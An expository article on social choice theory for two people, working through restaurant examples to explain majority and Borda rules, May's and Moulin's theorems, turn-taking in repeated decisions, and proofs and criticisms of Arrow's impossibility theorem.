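# Social choice for two people: combining preferences into one decision, and why no rule meets every fairness condition

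## Two people who must make one choice

Social choice theory is the study of methods for turning several people's preferences into one decision. Most of it concerns elections and committees, but the smallest case has only two people. For example, two friends who want to have dinner together but like different restaurants must choose one. In *Computational Social Choice*, Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026) give the similar example of a group deciding where to have lunch. They note that people in this position can usually think of some ad hoc solution, and may not realise that their problem belongs to a field of research.

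An ad hoc solution is often good enough, such as letting one friend decide because the other chose last time or doesn't much mind. Social choice theorists look for a method that the friends could adopt in advance, that would work whatever they turned out to want, and that would treat them both fairly.

### Preferences, profiles and rules

An *option* is anything the two people could choose together (much of the literature says "alternative"). Suppose the options are an Armenian restaurant (a), a Burmese one (b) and a Cuban one (c). Each person ranks them, and abc means the ranking with a first, b second and c last. A ranking has to include every option and be transitive, which means that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. To keep the examples small, assume that nobody is indifferent between any two restaurants.

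A ranking expresses *ordinal* preferences: which option a person likes better, and nothing about how much better. *Cardinal* preferences include the size of the difference. Two people can share the ranking abc while one would rate the restaurants 10, 9 and 0 out of ten and the other 10, 1 and 0. The friend who gives b a 9 would hardly notice a switch from a to b, and the friend who gives it a 1 would mind a great deal, yet their rankings are identical. (Whether a 9 from one person means the same as a 9 from another is a further difficulty.)

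The loss of information matters most when the two disagree. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) uses the example of Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, joint consuls of Rome in 59 BC and bitter opponents over policy. If Caesar prefers one policy and Bibulus the other, an arbitrator who knows only their rankings cannot weigh Caesar's gain against Bibulus's loss.

A *profile* is the two people's preferences over all the options, taken together. A *rule* is a method that turns every possible profile into a result. The requirement that a rule handle every profile comes from the American economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 work gave the subject its modern form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow imagined people looking for a procedure before anyone knew what their preferences were, so it had to work for whatever preferences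 they turned out to have. Such a rule is also useful when the preferences are already known. If someone misreported or misheard a ranking, checking whether the error changed the outcome means applying the same rule to a different profile.

Rules differ in what they produce. Some give a winner, or several tied winners. Others give a group ranking, which orders the options from best to worst for the pair. The option at the top is the winner, and the rest of the ranking shows where to go if, for example, the Burmese restaurant at the top is full. The pair generally can't work out that fallback from the winner alone. Other rules give a lottery, such as a coin toss between a and b.

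In this theory a rule is a complete list of profiles with the result for each. Two different sets of instructions count as one rule if they always lead to the same restaurant. Christian List, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, calculates that if there are *k* profiles and *l* possible results for each, there are *l* to the power *k* rules. Two people voting on two options can produce four profiles, and if ties are allowed, each profile has three possible results, which makes 3⁴ = 81 rules. With three restaurants and exactly one winner each time, there are 3³⁶ rules, or about 150 quadrillion. Nearly all of these are absurd, and theorists use fairness conditions to exclude them.

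### Thirty-six profiles, six cases

The exponent 36 comes from a simple count. Three options have six possible rankings: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba. Each of the two people can hold any of them, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 profiles. (If the two could also be indifferent between options, each would have 13 possible rankings, and there would be 169 profiles.)

If a rule doesn't depend on the names of the options, we need to check only six of the 36 profiles. We can fix the first person's ranking as abc and vary only the second person's, because every other profile is one of these six with the options renamed. For example, if the first person's ranking is cab and the second person's is abc, we can rename c as a, a as b, and b as c. The first person's ranking becomes abc and the second person's becomes bca, which is one of the six. Each case therefore stands for six profiles. A rule that always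 sent the pair to the Armenian restaurant would need all 36 rows, because it depends on an option's name.

An option is *Pareto-efficient*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if there is no other option that both people prefer to it. The mildest condition on a rule, Pareto efficiency, is that it picks only such options. This condition rules options out but doesn't determine which one should win. In an election example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, every voter ranks candidate B above candidate D. That is a good reason for D to lose, but it doesn't follow that B should win.

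If the second person's ranking is bca, both people put b above c, so c is ruled out. Option a remains because it is the first person's favourite, and b remains because it is the second person's. A person's favourite is always Pareto-efficient, because that person prefers nothing to it. If the two share a favourite, it is the only efficient option, since both prefer it to everything else. If their favourites differ, both favourites are efficient, and with three options the remaining one is also efficient only when the second person's ranking is cba, the exact reverse of the first person's abc. The two then disagree about every pair, so b, the middle option for both, is not ruled out.

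### Majority rule and the Borda rule

Two old, simple rules serve as a starting point. The first, *majority rule*, compares the options two at a time. One option beats another if more people prefer it, and the two tie if the numbers are equal.

The *Borda rule* uses each person's whole ranking. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and the option with the highest total wins. The totals also rank the options for the group. List's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 3, 2 and 1 points instead, which adds two points to every option's total when there are two people and leaves the order unchanged.

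In the table below, the first person's ranking is abc throughout.

| Second person's ranking | Pareto-efficient options | Majority rule, pair by pair | Borda points for a, b, c | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | a beats b and c; b beats c | 4, 2, 0 | a |
| acb | a | a beats b and c; b and c tie | 4, 1, 1 | a |
| bac | a, b | a and b tie; both beat c | 3, 3, 0 | a and b tie |
| bca | a, b | b beats c; a ties with both | 2, 3, 1 | b |
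| cab | a, c | a beats b; c ties with both | 3, 1, 2 | a |
| cba | a, b, c | every pair ties | 2, 2, 2 | all three tie |

In a group of two, a majority prefers one option to another only when both people do, so majority rule settles the pairs on which they already agree and calls every other pair a tie. In every row, the options that no other option beats are exactly the Pareto-efficient ones. So if the friends had already ruled out the restaurants that both would give up for the same alternative, a majority vote would not narrow their choice any further. Across the six cases, majority rule decides 9 of the 18 comparisons between pairs of options.

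Majority rule also fails to produce a group ranking in two of the cases. In bca, option a ties with both b and c, so a ranking would have to place b and c level too, but b beats c. The pair still gets a set of unbeaten options, a and b, but not a ranking. The same happens with cab. Each case stands for six profiles, so majority rule gives no coherent group ranking in 12 of the 36.

With two people, the only problem with majority rule is ties. Cycles, a well-known problem in larger groups, can't occur. If three people rank the options abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. But a majority of two people is both of them, so if a beats b and b beats c, both people prefer a to c, and c can't beat a.

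The Borda rule picks a single winner more often than majority rule does. It picks one in four of the six cases, or 24 of the 36 profiles, while majority rule leaves exactly one option unbeaten only in the 12 profiles where the two people share a favourite. The Borda rule also never picks an inefficient option. If both people rank one option above another, each gives the preferred one more points, so the other cannot have the highest total.

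It does this by treating places in a ranking as if they were amounts. When the second person's ranking is bca, switching from a to b moves the first person down one place in their ranking and the second person up two in theirs, so b wins by 3 points to 2. This is a sensible compromise if a place is worth about the same to both people. It may not be, because the first person could be the one who rates the restaurants 10, 1 and 0, and a ranking would not show this.

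The Borda rule also gives different results for bac and bca, even though in both rows the first person prefers a to b and the second person prefers b to a. It produces a tie for bac and a win for b for bca. The only difference is that the second person has moved the Cuban restaurant from last place to the middle, and it isn't a serious contender in either case, since both people would rather go to the Burmese one. Some people find it unreasonable that this move affects the result. Others reply that the position of c is at least some evidence of how strongly the second person prefers b to a, and that the rule should use it because so little other information is available.

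### Where the subject came from, and why two is a special number

Both rules became well known through two eighteenth-century Frenchmen. Jean-Charles de Borda, a naval officer and mathematician, defended the points system now named after him. In a 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions, the Marquis de Condorcet argued for comparing options in pairs. He also discovered the three-person cycle described above. Ramon Llull had already proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus had proposed a variant of Borda's count in the fifteenth century. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, independently rediscovered some of these ideas in the nineteenth century.

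All of these people started from a particular method and examined how it behaved. In 1951, Arrow instead listed the properties that a good rule ought to have and asked which rules have them. He found that with three or more options, no rule has all the properties on his list, and this holds for any group of two or more people.

Most later work concerns larger groups, and its results do not always apply to two people. Strictly speaking, majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are different rules, because they apply to different lists of profiles, and they also behave differently. If nobody abstains, three people voting on two options can produce eight combinations of votes, none of which is a tie. Two people can produce only four, and the two in which they disagree are ties.

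The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, thought a pair differs from every larger group because it has no majority that could override the individual. Adding a single member makes a majority possible. He thought Napoleon was better off as one of three consuls than as one of two, because he needed to win over only one colleague to control the other legally. Simmel also reported the view that Rome's two consuls may have been a better safeguard against would-be monarchs than the nine chief officials of Athens.

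In a group of two, each person has a veto, because either can prevent a unanimous verdict and there is no third vote to break the tie. A friend who refuses to rank the Burmese restaurant above the Armenian one can block that verdict but can't make the pair choose the Armenian restaurant, because the other friend can refuse too.

Two-person choice has therefore become its own research subject. In *Two principles for two-person social choice* (2025), Cailloux, Núñez and Sanver compare the prominent rules that use only two rankings. Echenique and Núñez describe bargaining between two sides over a common policy as a widespread problem in political economy, where the two sides are parties or chambers of a legislature rather than the two friends.

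## Why equal treatment produces ties

When one friend ranks the restaurants abc and the other ranks them bac, majority rule and the Borda rule both leave a and b tied. Any rule that treats the two friends alike and the restaurants alike, and never picks an inefficient option, must produce ties for some pairs of rankings.

### Three conditions

A rule is *anonymous* if its result stays the same when the two people swap rankings. If an anonymous rule picks the Armenian restaurant when the first friend's ranking is abc and the second's is bac, it must also pick that restaurant when the first friend's ranking is bac and the second's is abc.

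A rule is *neutral* if renaming the options in both rankings renames the result in the same way. Suppose a neutral rule picks a at some profile. If we swap a and b in both rankings, the rule must now pick b. This condition reduced the 36 profiles for three restaurants to six cases.

A rule is *resolute* if it names exactly one option at every profile, without ties or lotteries.

A rule can easily satisfy any two of anonymity, neutrality and resoluteness. Always going to the Armenian restaurant is anonymous and resolute, and always going to the first friend's favourite is neutral and resolute. As Xia (2022) points out in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, a rule that declares every option tied at every profile is anonymous and neutral, but it never selects a single option.

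### May's theorem

May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a definite result for every profile, which may be a tie, and it must be anonymous, neutral and *positively responsive*. Positive responsiveness means that if *a* wins or ties, and someone then shifts towards *a* while nobody else changes, *a* must win outright.

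Suppose one friend votes for restaurant a and the other for restaurant b, and the rule picks a. If both reverse their votes, neutrality requires the rule to pick b. But the friends have only exchanged votes, so anonymity requires it to pick a. The same contradiction follows if the rule first picks b, so the result must be a tie. If the friend who voted for b then switches to a, positive responsiveness makes a the winner. The rule therefore picks a winner when the friends agree and produces a tie when they disagree.

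Positive responsiveness has more effect if the friends can also be indifferent. When one prefers a and the other doesn't mind, majority rule picks a by one vote to none. Under a unanimity rule, which needs both people to prefer a, this would be a tie. Hansen (2009), in lecture slides with the same title as May's article, uses unanimity as an example of a rule that fails positive responsiveness.

May thought that choices among more than two options would reduce to the two-option case, since one could build the group's choice from its preferences over each pair. Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen reproduces, that this works only if the pairwise results are transitive. He added that with more than two options many methods satisfy May's conditions, including the Borda rule, which adds up ranks. Majority rule can fail to give even two people a transitive group ranking, as when one ranks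 three restaurants abc and the other bca, so the case of three restaurants needs a separate argument.

### The proof for any number of options

Suppose one person ranks a first, b second and the remaining options in some order. The other ranks b first, a second and the rest in the same order. Assume an anonymous and neutral rule picks a alone.

1. Let the two people exchange rankings. By anonymity, the rule still picks a.
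2. Rename a as b and b as a in both rankings. By neutrality, the rule now picks b.
3. These two steps have restored the original profile, because the first person again ranks a, b and then the rest, and the second again ranks b, a and then the rest. The rule would have to pick a alone and b alone at the same profile, which is impossible.

The same contradiction follows if the rule picks b. An efficient rule can't pick any of the remaining options, because both people prefer a to all of them. So no rule for two people is anonymous, neutral, efficient and resolute, however many options they have.

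The proof holds however the rule uses the rankings. Asking the friends for ratings may not break the tie. If one rates a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0 and the other rates them at 9, 10 and 0, exchanging the friends and swapping the names a and b restores the original ratings. Ratings of 10, 9, 0 and 1, 10, 0 would break the symmetry, so a rule could favour b. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version. If exchanging two tied contenders leaves all the available information unchanged, a rule that ignores names can't put one above the other. Breaking the tie requires something outside that information, such as a coin toss or an order fixed in advance.

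With three restaurants, we can check where the trouble lies. In the table, the first person's ranking is again abc.

| Second person's ranking | Renaming that restores the profile after an exchange | Sole winners that anonymity and neutrality allow | Efficient options among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | none needed | a, b or c | a |
| acb | b and c swap names | a | a |
| bac | a and b swap names | c | none |
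| bca | no renaming works | a, b or c | a or b |
| cab | no renaming works | a, b or c | a or c |
| cba | a and c swap names | b | b |

The only ranking by the second person that forces an efficient rule to tie is bac. It stands for six of the 36 profiles, so the friends could have a single winner in the other 30 without unequal treatment. The Borda rule picks a single winner in only 24, because it also ties when the second person's ranking is cba, even though choosing b there would favour neither friend.

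The choices for bca and cab depend on each other, because swapping the two people and then renaming the options turns one case into the other. A rule that picks b for bca must therefore pick a for cab, as the Borda rule does.

The table also shows how few resolute rules are both neutral and anonymous. A formula in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) gives 3⁶ = 729 neutral and resolute rules for this case, out of about 150 quadrillion resolute ones. Anonymity reduces the 729 to nine, because it leaves three choices when the second person's ranking is abc, three for the linked pair bca and cab, and only one for each of the other rankings. All nine rules pick c when the second person's ranking is bac, so all are inefficient.

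### Moulin's condition

Some larger groups don't have this problem. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that an anonymous, neutral, efficient and resolute rule exists exactly when the number of people has no prime divisor less than or equal to the number of options. Bubboloni and Gori (2016), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, write the same condition as gcd(*h*, *n*!) = 1, where *h* is the number of people, *n* is the number of options and gcd is the greatest common divisor.

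Two people always fail the condition, because their number is divisible by the prime 2 and any choice involves at least two options. Three people meet it with two options, and majority rule works for them. They fail it with three options. If their rankings are abc, bca and cab, moving every ranking to the next person and renaming the options in a circle restores the profile, so no option can win alone. Five people meet the condition with up to four options. A hundred people fail it even with two, because they might split fifty-fifty.

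The general proof works like the one for two people. If some number *d* greater than 1 divides the number of people and doesn't exceed the number of options, we can split the people into *d* equal groups. Each group ranks the same *d* options at the top, but in a different rotation, and all groups rank the remaining options below in the same order. Any efficient, anonymous and neutral rule must declare those *d* options tied. With two people, *d* is 2 and each group is one person.

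A large electorate can fail Moulin's condition with little practical effect, because exact symmetry is rare among many voters. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) compares ways of breaking ties under points systems such as the Borda rule. With a fixed order of options or a fixed tie-breaking voter, the likelihood of unequal treatment falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of voters. With better methods, it falls much faster. But two friends choosing between two restaurants disagree, and so tie, half the time if every profile is equally likely.

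### Giving up one condition

If the friends drop anonymity, one of them can have a casting vote, which is a much smaller privilege than always getting one's way. Under the Borda rule, the first friend's casting vote would matter in 12 of the 36 profiles. Xia proposes tie-breaking that departs from equal treatment only when no single winner could satisfy it, and proves that every anonymous and neutral rule has such a tie-breaker. For the Borda rule, it would pick b when the rankings are abc and cba, so the casting vote would be needed only in the six profiles where a tie is unavoidable.

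Dropping neutrality means favouring an option, for example by settling ties in alphabetical order. Sometimes there is a good reason to do this. List's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the presumption of innocence, which makes acquittal the default in a jury's decision. No comparable reason favours the Armenian restaurant over the Burmese one. A fixed order can also favour one person, even though it may look impersonal. If one friend usually wants Armenian food and the other Burmese, alphabetical order settles those ties in favour of the first friend.

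The friends could instead give up resoluteness and accept the tie, but they still need to decide where to eat. They can toss a coin, which gives each an equal chance but still disappoints one of them. They can also look for new information. Feys describes a 2010 Wimbledon match whose final set ended 70–68. The tournament later changed its rules so that a short playoff would settle a final set tied at 12–12. Feys regards this as moving the arbitrariness elsewhere, because the earlier play doesn't determine who wins the playoff. That seems too harsh, since the players still settle the match by playing tennis. Similarly, the friends could consider which of them would have the longer journey home, which might be a better basis for the decision than a coin toss.

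Moulin's second theorem covers rules that are anonymous, neutral and resolute but need not be efficient. Such rules exist exactly when the number of options is not a sum of divisors of the number of people, counting only divisors greater than 1 and allowing repeats. For two people the only such divisor is 2, so these rules exist exactly when the number of options is odd.

With three restaurants and the rankings abc and bac, such a rule must send the friends to the Cuban restaurant, which both rank last. The same absurd result can occur with five restaurants. If the rankings are abcde and badce, exchanging the friends' rankings and then swapping the names of a and b and of c and d restores the original profile, so only e can win, and both friends rank it last. With four restaurants and the rankings abcd and badc, the same swaps rename every restaurant, so none can win.

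If the friends want a complete group ranking without ties, even giving up efficiency doesn't help. Bubboloni and Gori (2015) prove in *Anonymous and neutral majority rules* that anonymous and neutral rules of this kind exist only under Moulin's stricter condition, which two people never satisfy. If the friends' rankings are abc and bac, the rule could place c first, but it would still have to order a and b. Exchanging the friends and swapping the names a and b would reverse whichever order the rule gave, even though the pair of rankings would stay the same.

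### Smaller ties and equal numbers of wins

Two people can't always avoid ties, but they never need a tie among more than two options. Ozkes and Sanver show this with a rule in which each person votes for a favourite. An option wins if both people vote for it; otherwise their two favourites tie, and a second vote between those two would also tie. For the rankings abc and cba, the Borda rule ties all three options, and voting this way among them narrows the tie to a and c.

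They also propose a weaker form of neutrality, *consequential neutrality*, which requires a resolute rule to choose each option in the same number of profiles. For example, suppose two people are choosing among restaurants a, b and c, and a shared favourite always wins. When their favourites differ, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each restaurant wins the 4 profiles where it is the shared favourite and the 8 where the other favourite is the restaurant it beats, for a total of 12 of the 36 profiles.

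This rule is anonymous, efficient and resolute. Ozkes and Sanver prove that the approach works for two people whenever the number of options is odd. They use a different construction for four or more options, including even numbers. When the friends' favourites are a and b, it picks a if both friends rank c and d in the same order, and b otherwise. Each favourite wins in half the profiles with that tie, but the order of c and d has nothing to do with whether the friends should go to a or b. Either friend could also reverse the result by misreporting that order.

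The case with two options is the exception. Efficiency requires each option to win in the one profile where both people prefer it. Anonymity requires the same option to win in both profiles where they disagree, so one option wins in three profiles and the other wins in one.

Consequential neutrality is a weak guarantee for an actual pair of friends, because it gives every possible profile the same weight. If one friend's favourite is always the Armenian restaurant and the other's is always the Burmese, the three-restaurant rule always selects the Armenian. The Burmese restaurant wins in twelve profiles, but that doesn't help the second friend, because the pair's preferences never match any of them.

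### Taking turns

Friends who eat together every week know who got their way last time, which a single preference profile leaves out. Once one of them has given way, swapping the two people no longer restores the original situation. A rule can therefore favour the friend who gave way last time without depending on either one's name.

Lackner's model of *perpetual voting*, introduced in 2020, covers repeated decisions where nobody knows later preferences in advance. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives the example of friends who go out every week, where a simple majority vote would take them to the pizza place every time. One of Lackner's conditions, simple proportionality, applies when each voter approves only one option and never changes it. Each option should then win in proportion to its number of supporters, so two friends who always want different restaurants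 should each get their choice half the time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) develops the broader idea that a given share of voters should be able to control the same share of decisions.

If one friend chose for the first six months and the other for the next six, each would choose half the dinners, but the arrangement would still be unfair because each could go six months without a satisfactory one. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) also discusses *bounded dry spells*, a condition that limits how long anyone can go without a satisfactory result. Alternating whenever the friends disagree keeps this limit as low as possible.

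Strict alternation by week can waste a turn, however. Suppose the first friend chooses in week one, and in week two, the second friend's turn, both want the Cuban restaurant. In week three they disagree again and the first friend chooses, so the second friend has used a turn on a dinner they both wanted. Lackner's *independence of uncontroversial decisions* prevents this by requiring that a round in which some option satisfies everyone has no effect on other rounds. The second friend would then choose in week three.

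Counting turns also ignores how much each decision matters. *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016) considers several issues together and defines a person's proportional share, which for two people is half of what someone would get by having their way on everything. Suppose the friends must choose a holiday, a film and a lunch. Each values getting their way at 10 for the holiday, 1 for the film and 1 for the lunch, and values losing at 0, so each person's share is 6. Whoever loses the holiday can get at most 2 from the other decisions, so no set of choices gives both friends their share. *Fair Public Decision Making* also considers weaker standards, including one that requires only that each person would reach their share if one more issue went their way. Giving one friend the holiday and the other the film and the lunch meets this standard.

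The friends still have to decide who goes first. Before the first dinner they have no history to consult, so if their rankings are abc and bac, they face the original tie again. They can toss a coin for the first turn. If the dinners matter equally and the friends alternate whenever they disagree, winning the toss is worth at most one extra dinner.

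## Arrow's theorem for two people

A rule that treats both friends alike and all restaurants alike can't avoid ties. Kenneth Arrow required less equality. He allowed a rule to declare ties, favour one restaurant, or give one friend more influence than the other, as long as that friend doesn't get their way on everything. But he also required a full group ranking, in which the order of any two restaurants depends only on how the friends rank those two. With three or more restaurants, every efficient rule that produces such a ranking makes one friend a dictator.

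### The conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions in the form that is now standard:

1. *All profiles allowed.* The rule gives a result for every possible pair of rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. *A complete and transitive group ranking.* For any two options, the group ranking either puts one above the other or ties them. If a is at least as high as b, and b is at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c.
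3. *Pareto.* If both people prefer one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
4. *Arrow's independence.* If each person ranks a and b the same way in two profiles, the group ranking must also order a and b the same way in both. The usual name is "independence of irrelevant alternatives".
5. *No dictator.* Neither person's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the other person prefers.

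Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. With only two restaurants, majority rule meets them all, because there is no third restaurant whose ranking could conflict with a tie between the two.

The Borda rule fails only independence. It puts b above a when the rankings are abc and bca, but ties them when the second friend's ranking changes to bac, although neither friend has changed their mind about a and b.

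### The first published proof

Arrow published the theorem in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* in 1950, a year before his book. The paper proves it for two people and three options. He explained that three options were enough, since a rule that can't rank three can't rank more. The limit to two people was more serious, because a rule might exist for three people even if none exists for two. Arrow stated that his results hold for any number of people, but he didn't prove this in the paper.

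Arrow also used slightly different conditions. Instead of Pareto, he assumed that an option never falls in the group ranking when people rank it higher, and that no pair of options has an order fixed in advance. Together with independence, these assumptions imply Pareto. Since the order of a and b isn't fixed, the group ranks a above b in some profile. If both people now move a to the top of their rankings, the group still ranks a above b. By independence, it must do so in every profile where both prefer a to b.

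### The proof on a table of 36 cells

We can see the whole argument by writing out the 36 profiles for three restaurants. The rows below give the first person's ranking and the columns give the second person's. Each cell shows the group rankings that Pareto requires, where a>b means the group ranks a above b.

| | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **abc** | abc | a>b, a>c | a>c, b>c | b>c | a>b | – |
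| **acb** | a>b, a>c | acb | a>c | – | a>b, c>b | c>b |
| **bac** | a>c, b>c | a>c | bac | b>a, b>c | – | b>a |
| **bca** | b>c | – | b>a, b>c | bca | c>a | b>a, c>a |
| **cab** | a>b | a>b, c>b | – | c>a | cab | c>a, c>b |
| **cba** | – | c>b | b>a | b>a, c>a | c>a, c>b | cba |

Each of the 36 profiles contains three pairs of options, which makes 108 comparisons. The Pareto condition settles the 54 on which the two people agree. *Another Graphical Proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Paul Hansen, 2002) sorts the other 54 into six types of conflict. In one type, for example, the first person prefers a to b and the second prefers b to a. Each type appears in nine profiles.

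Independence requires a rule to settle all nine conflicts of a type in the same way. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) expresses this mathematically by splitting the rule into separate functions, one for each pair of options. A rule for this table therefore involves only six decisions. Each can favour the first person, favour the second person or end in a tie, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rules, of which only two satisfy transitivity.

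A class handout, *Proof of Arrow's Theorem for 2 person, 3 alternative case* (2007), begins with the rankings abc and bca. Both people prefer b to c, but they disagree about a and b. Suppose the rule puts a above b, as the first person wants. Then the group ranking is abc, which also puts a above c. The second person prefers c to a, so the first person has now won a second type of conflict. By independence, the first person wins it in all nine profiles where it appears. Four more profiles settle the remaining types:

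| First person | Second person | Conflict already settled | Pareto | Group ranking | New conflict settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | bca | a>b | b>c | abc | a>c |
| cab | bca | a>b | c>a | cab | c>b |
| bac | cba | a>c | b>a | bac | b>c |
| cba | bac | c>b | b>a | cba | c>a |
| bca | cab | b>c | c>a | bca | b>a |

The first person now wins all six types of conflict and is therefore a dictator. If the rule had put b above a at the start, the same argument with the two people exchanged would show that the second person is a dictator. Hansen observes that how the rule settles the first conflict in effect determines who the dictator is.

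The remaining possibility is that a and b tie when the first person's ranking is abc and the second's is bca. Both people prefer b to c, so b is above c in the group ranking. Since a ties with b, a must be above c too. By independence, a is then above c whenever the first person prefers a to c and the second prefers c to a. This is the case when the rankings are acb and cba, so a is again above c. Both people now prefer c to b, so a must also be above b. But they disagree about a and b just as they did before, so by independence a and b must tie, which is a contradiction.

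The table leaves out indifference, but the result still holds when indifference is allowed. Suppose the first person is the dictator in the table and prefers a to b, while the second is indifferent between them. Let the first person's ranking be acb, and let the second put c above both a and b. The first person decides the conflict over a and c, so a is above c in the group ranking. Both prefer c to b, so c is above b, and therefore a is above b. By independence, a stays above b wherever the two people put c.

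Arrow's proof ends slightly differently. He showed that letting either person win one conflict creates a dictator, so every conflict has to be a tie. He then showed that these ties lead to a contradiction. Suppose the two people's rankings are abc and cab. Both prefer a to b, and they disagree about b and c, so the group must rank a above b and tie b with c. The group must therefore rank a above c. But the two people also disagree about a and c, so a and c should tie. Majority rule sometimes fails to give a group ranking for the same reason.

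### A proof with only one profile

All these arguments compare what a rule does in different profiles. Ian Little objected in 1952 that there was no reason to expect consistency across profiles. He argued that if people's tastes change, we need a new ranking, and it needn't resemble the old one. The economist Paul Samuelson also thought that one profile was enough.

Feldman and Serrano's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* shows that a version of the theorem holds even then. It replaces independence with a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *single-profile neutrality*. Under this condition, if two people disagree about two pairs of options in the same way, the group ranking must settle both disagreements alike. Ordinary neutrality is weaker because it only requires that if we rename the options, the group ranking stays the same apart from the new names.

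Feldman and Serrano also assume some diversity of opinion, in which both people prefer a to b but disagree about whether a is better than c and whether b is better than c. With three options, one person must then rank them abc and the other cab. Suppose the first person ranks them abc.

By the Pareto condition, the group ranks a above b. If it ranks a above c, the first person wins a conflict and, by single-profile neutrality, wins every other conflict too. If it ranks c above a, the second person wins every conflict for the same reason. If it ranks a and c as tied, it must rank c above b, because a is above b. The second person then wins the conflict over b and c, and therefore every conflict, including the one over a and c, which contradicts the tie. One of the two people is therefore a dictator.

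Feldman and Serrano give five examples, each of which fails exactly one condition:

| First person | Second person | Group result | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | cab | a>b, and c ties with both | transitivity |
| abc | cab | all three tie | Pareto |
| abc | cab | acb | single-profile neutrality |
| abc | cab | abc | no dictator |
| acb | cab | a and c tie, both above b | diversity |

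Majority rule produces the first and last results. The Borda rule would produce the third, acb, which follows the first person's preference between a and c and the second person's between b and c. This looks like a reasonable compromise, which is a reason to doubt single-profile neutrality.

### Samuelson's chocolates

Samuelson called the neutrality condition "gratuitous" and attacked it with an example. Two hungry people have to share a box of 100 chocolates, and each wants as many as possible. Many people would think it better to give one chocolate to the second person than to let the first have all 100, so (99, 1) should rank above (100, 0). The first person opposes this change and the second favours it. They disagree in the same way about moving from any other division to (0, 100), so single-profile neutrality requires (0, 100) to rank above every other division.

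Feldman and Serrano reply that we could decline to rank (99, 1) above (100, 0). If these two divisions tie, all 101 divisions tie, which is consistent. They add that majority voting satisfies the same neutrality condition, as does any procedure that counts preferences regardless of their strength.

The first reply works only if the pair can't waste any chocolates. Suppose they can have 50 each, have 40 each and throw 20 away, or give all 100 to the first person, written (100, 0). Both prefer 50 each to 40 each, but they disagree about how each of these compares with (100, 0). If every disagreement is a tie, 50 each and 40 each both tie with (100, 0), so they should tie with each other, but 50 each must rank higher because both people prefer it. This is the profile from Feldman and Serrano's proof, with (100, 0) as c.

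Their point about majority voting is also weak here. Counting preferences is reasonable when we know nothing else, but we know how many chocolates each person would get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection with a rich man and a poor man. Under single-profile neutrality, if taking money from the rich man to help the poor one is an improvement, then so is taking money from the poor man if their fortunes are reversed.

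Arrow's independence condition only restricts how a rule ranks the same two options in different profiles, so a rule can favour the first transfer of a chocolate and oppose the last one. Samuelson's example is therefore a good objection to single-profile neutrality, which forbids this, but not to Arrow's original theorem.

That theorem doesn't apply to the full box of chocolates. Arrow pointed out in 1950 that if there is only one good and everyone wants more of it for themselves, we know each person's ranking in advance. Only one profile is then possible, and the pair could rank the divisions by how equal they are. The theorem applies again when there are two goods. In Arrow's example, two people share ten units of each, and the first person can have 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3. The second person gets the rest. Either person could rank these three divisions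 in any order, depending on how much they like each good, so all the profiles in the table are possible.

### The less disputed conditions

Arrow himself favored relaxing the requirement to handle all profiles. He concluded that people's values must be similar enough to exclude the troublesome profiles. Two old friends might know each other's tastes well enough to exclude them, but their rule could fail if one friend unexpectedly came to like Cuban food.

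Few people reject the Pareto condition. Arrow called it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The main objections concern choices that seem to be one person's private business.

The ban on dictators has also attracted little criticism, although a dictator in Arrow's sense needn't have any power. If one friend always copies the other's ranking, both count as dictators, because the group ranking always matches both of their rankings. But two friends can both be dictators only if they never disagree. When all profiles are possible, the group ranking also matches the dictator's in the 30 profiles where the friends' rankings differ.

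When friends take turns choosing dinner, each dinner has a dictator, but this seems fair because the dictator changes. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a single decision based only on rankings, with no record of who chose last time.

### Whether independence is reasonable

Arrow defended independence with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after people have voted. He thought the officials should cross out the name and use the remaining preferences, so that the result wouldn't depend on when the candidate died. The Borda rule can fail this test with two people. If their rankings are abc and bca, b beats a by 3 points to 2. If c, the Cuban restaurant, closes and we count again, a and b tie with one point each.

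However, this example makes one option unavailable without changing anyone's preferences, so it concerns contraction independence. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two different conditions.

Arrow's example of bread and wine is more relevant. Suppose everyone agrees on a fair division in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than others. Arrow thought that if all the wine were then lost, the wine-lovers should not get extra bread, because people's tastes for things they can't have should not affect how they share what is left.

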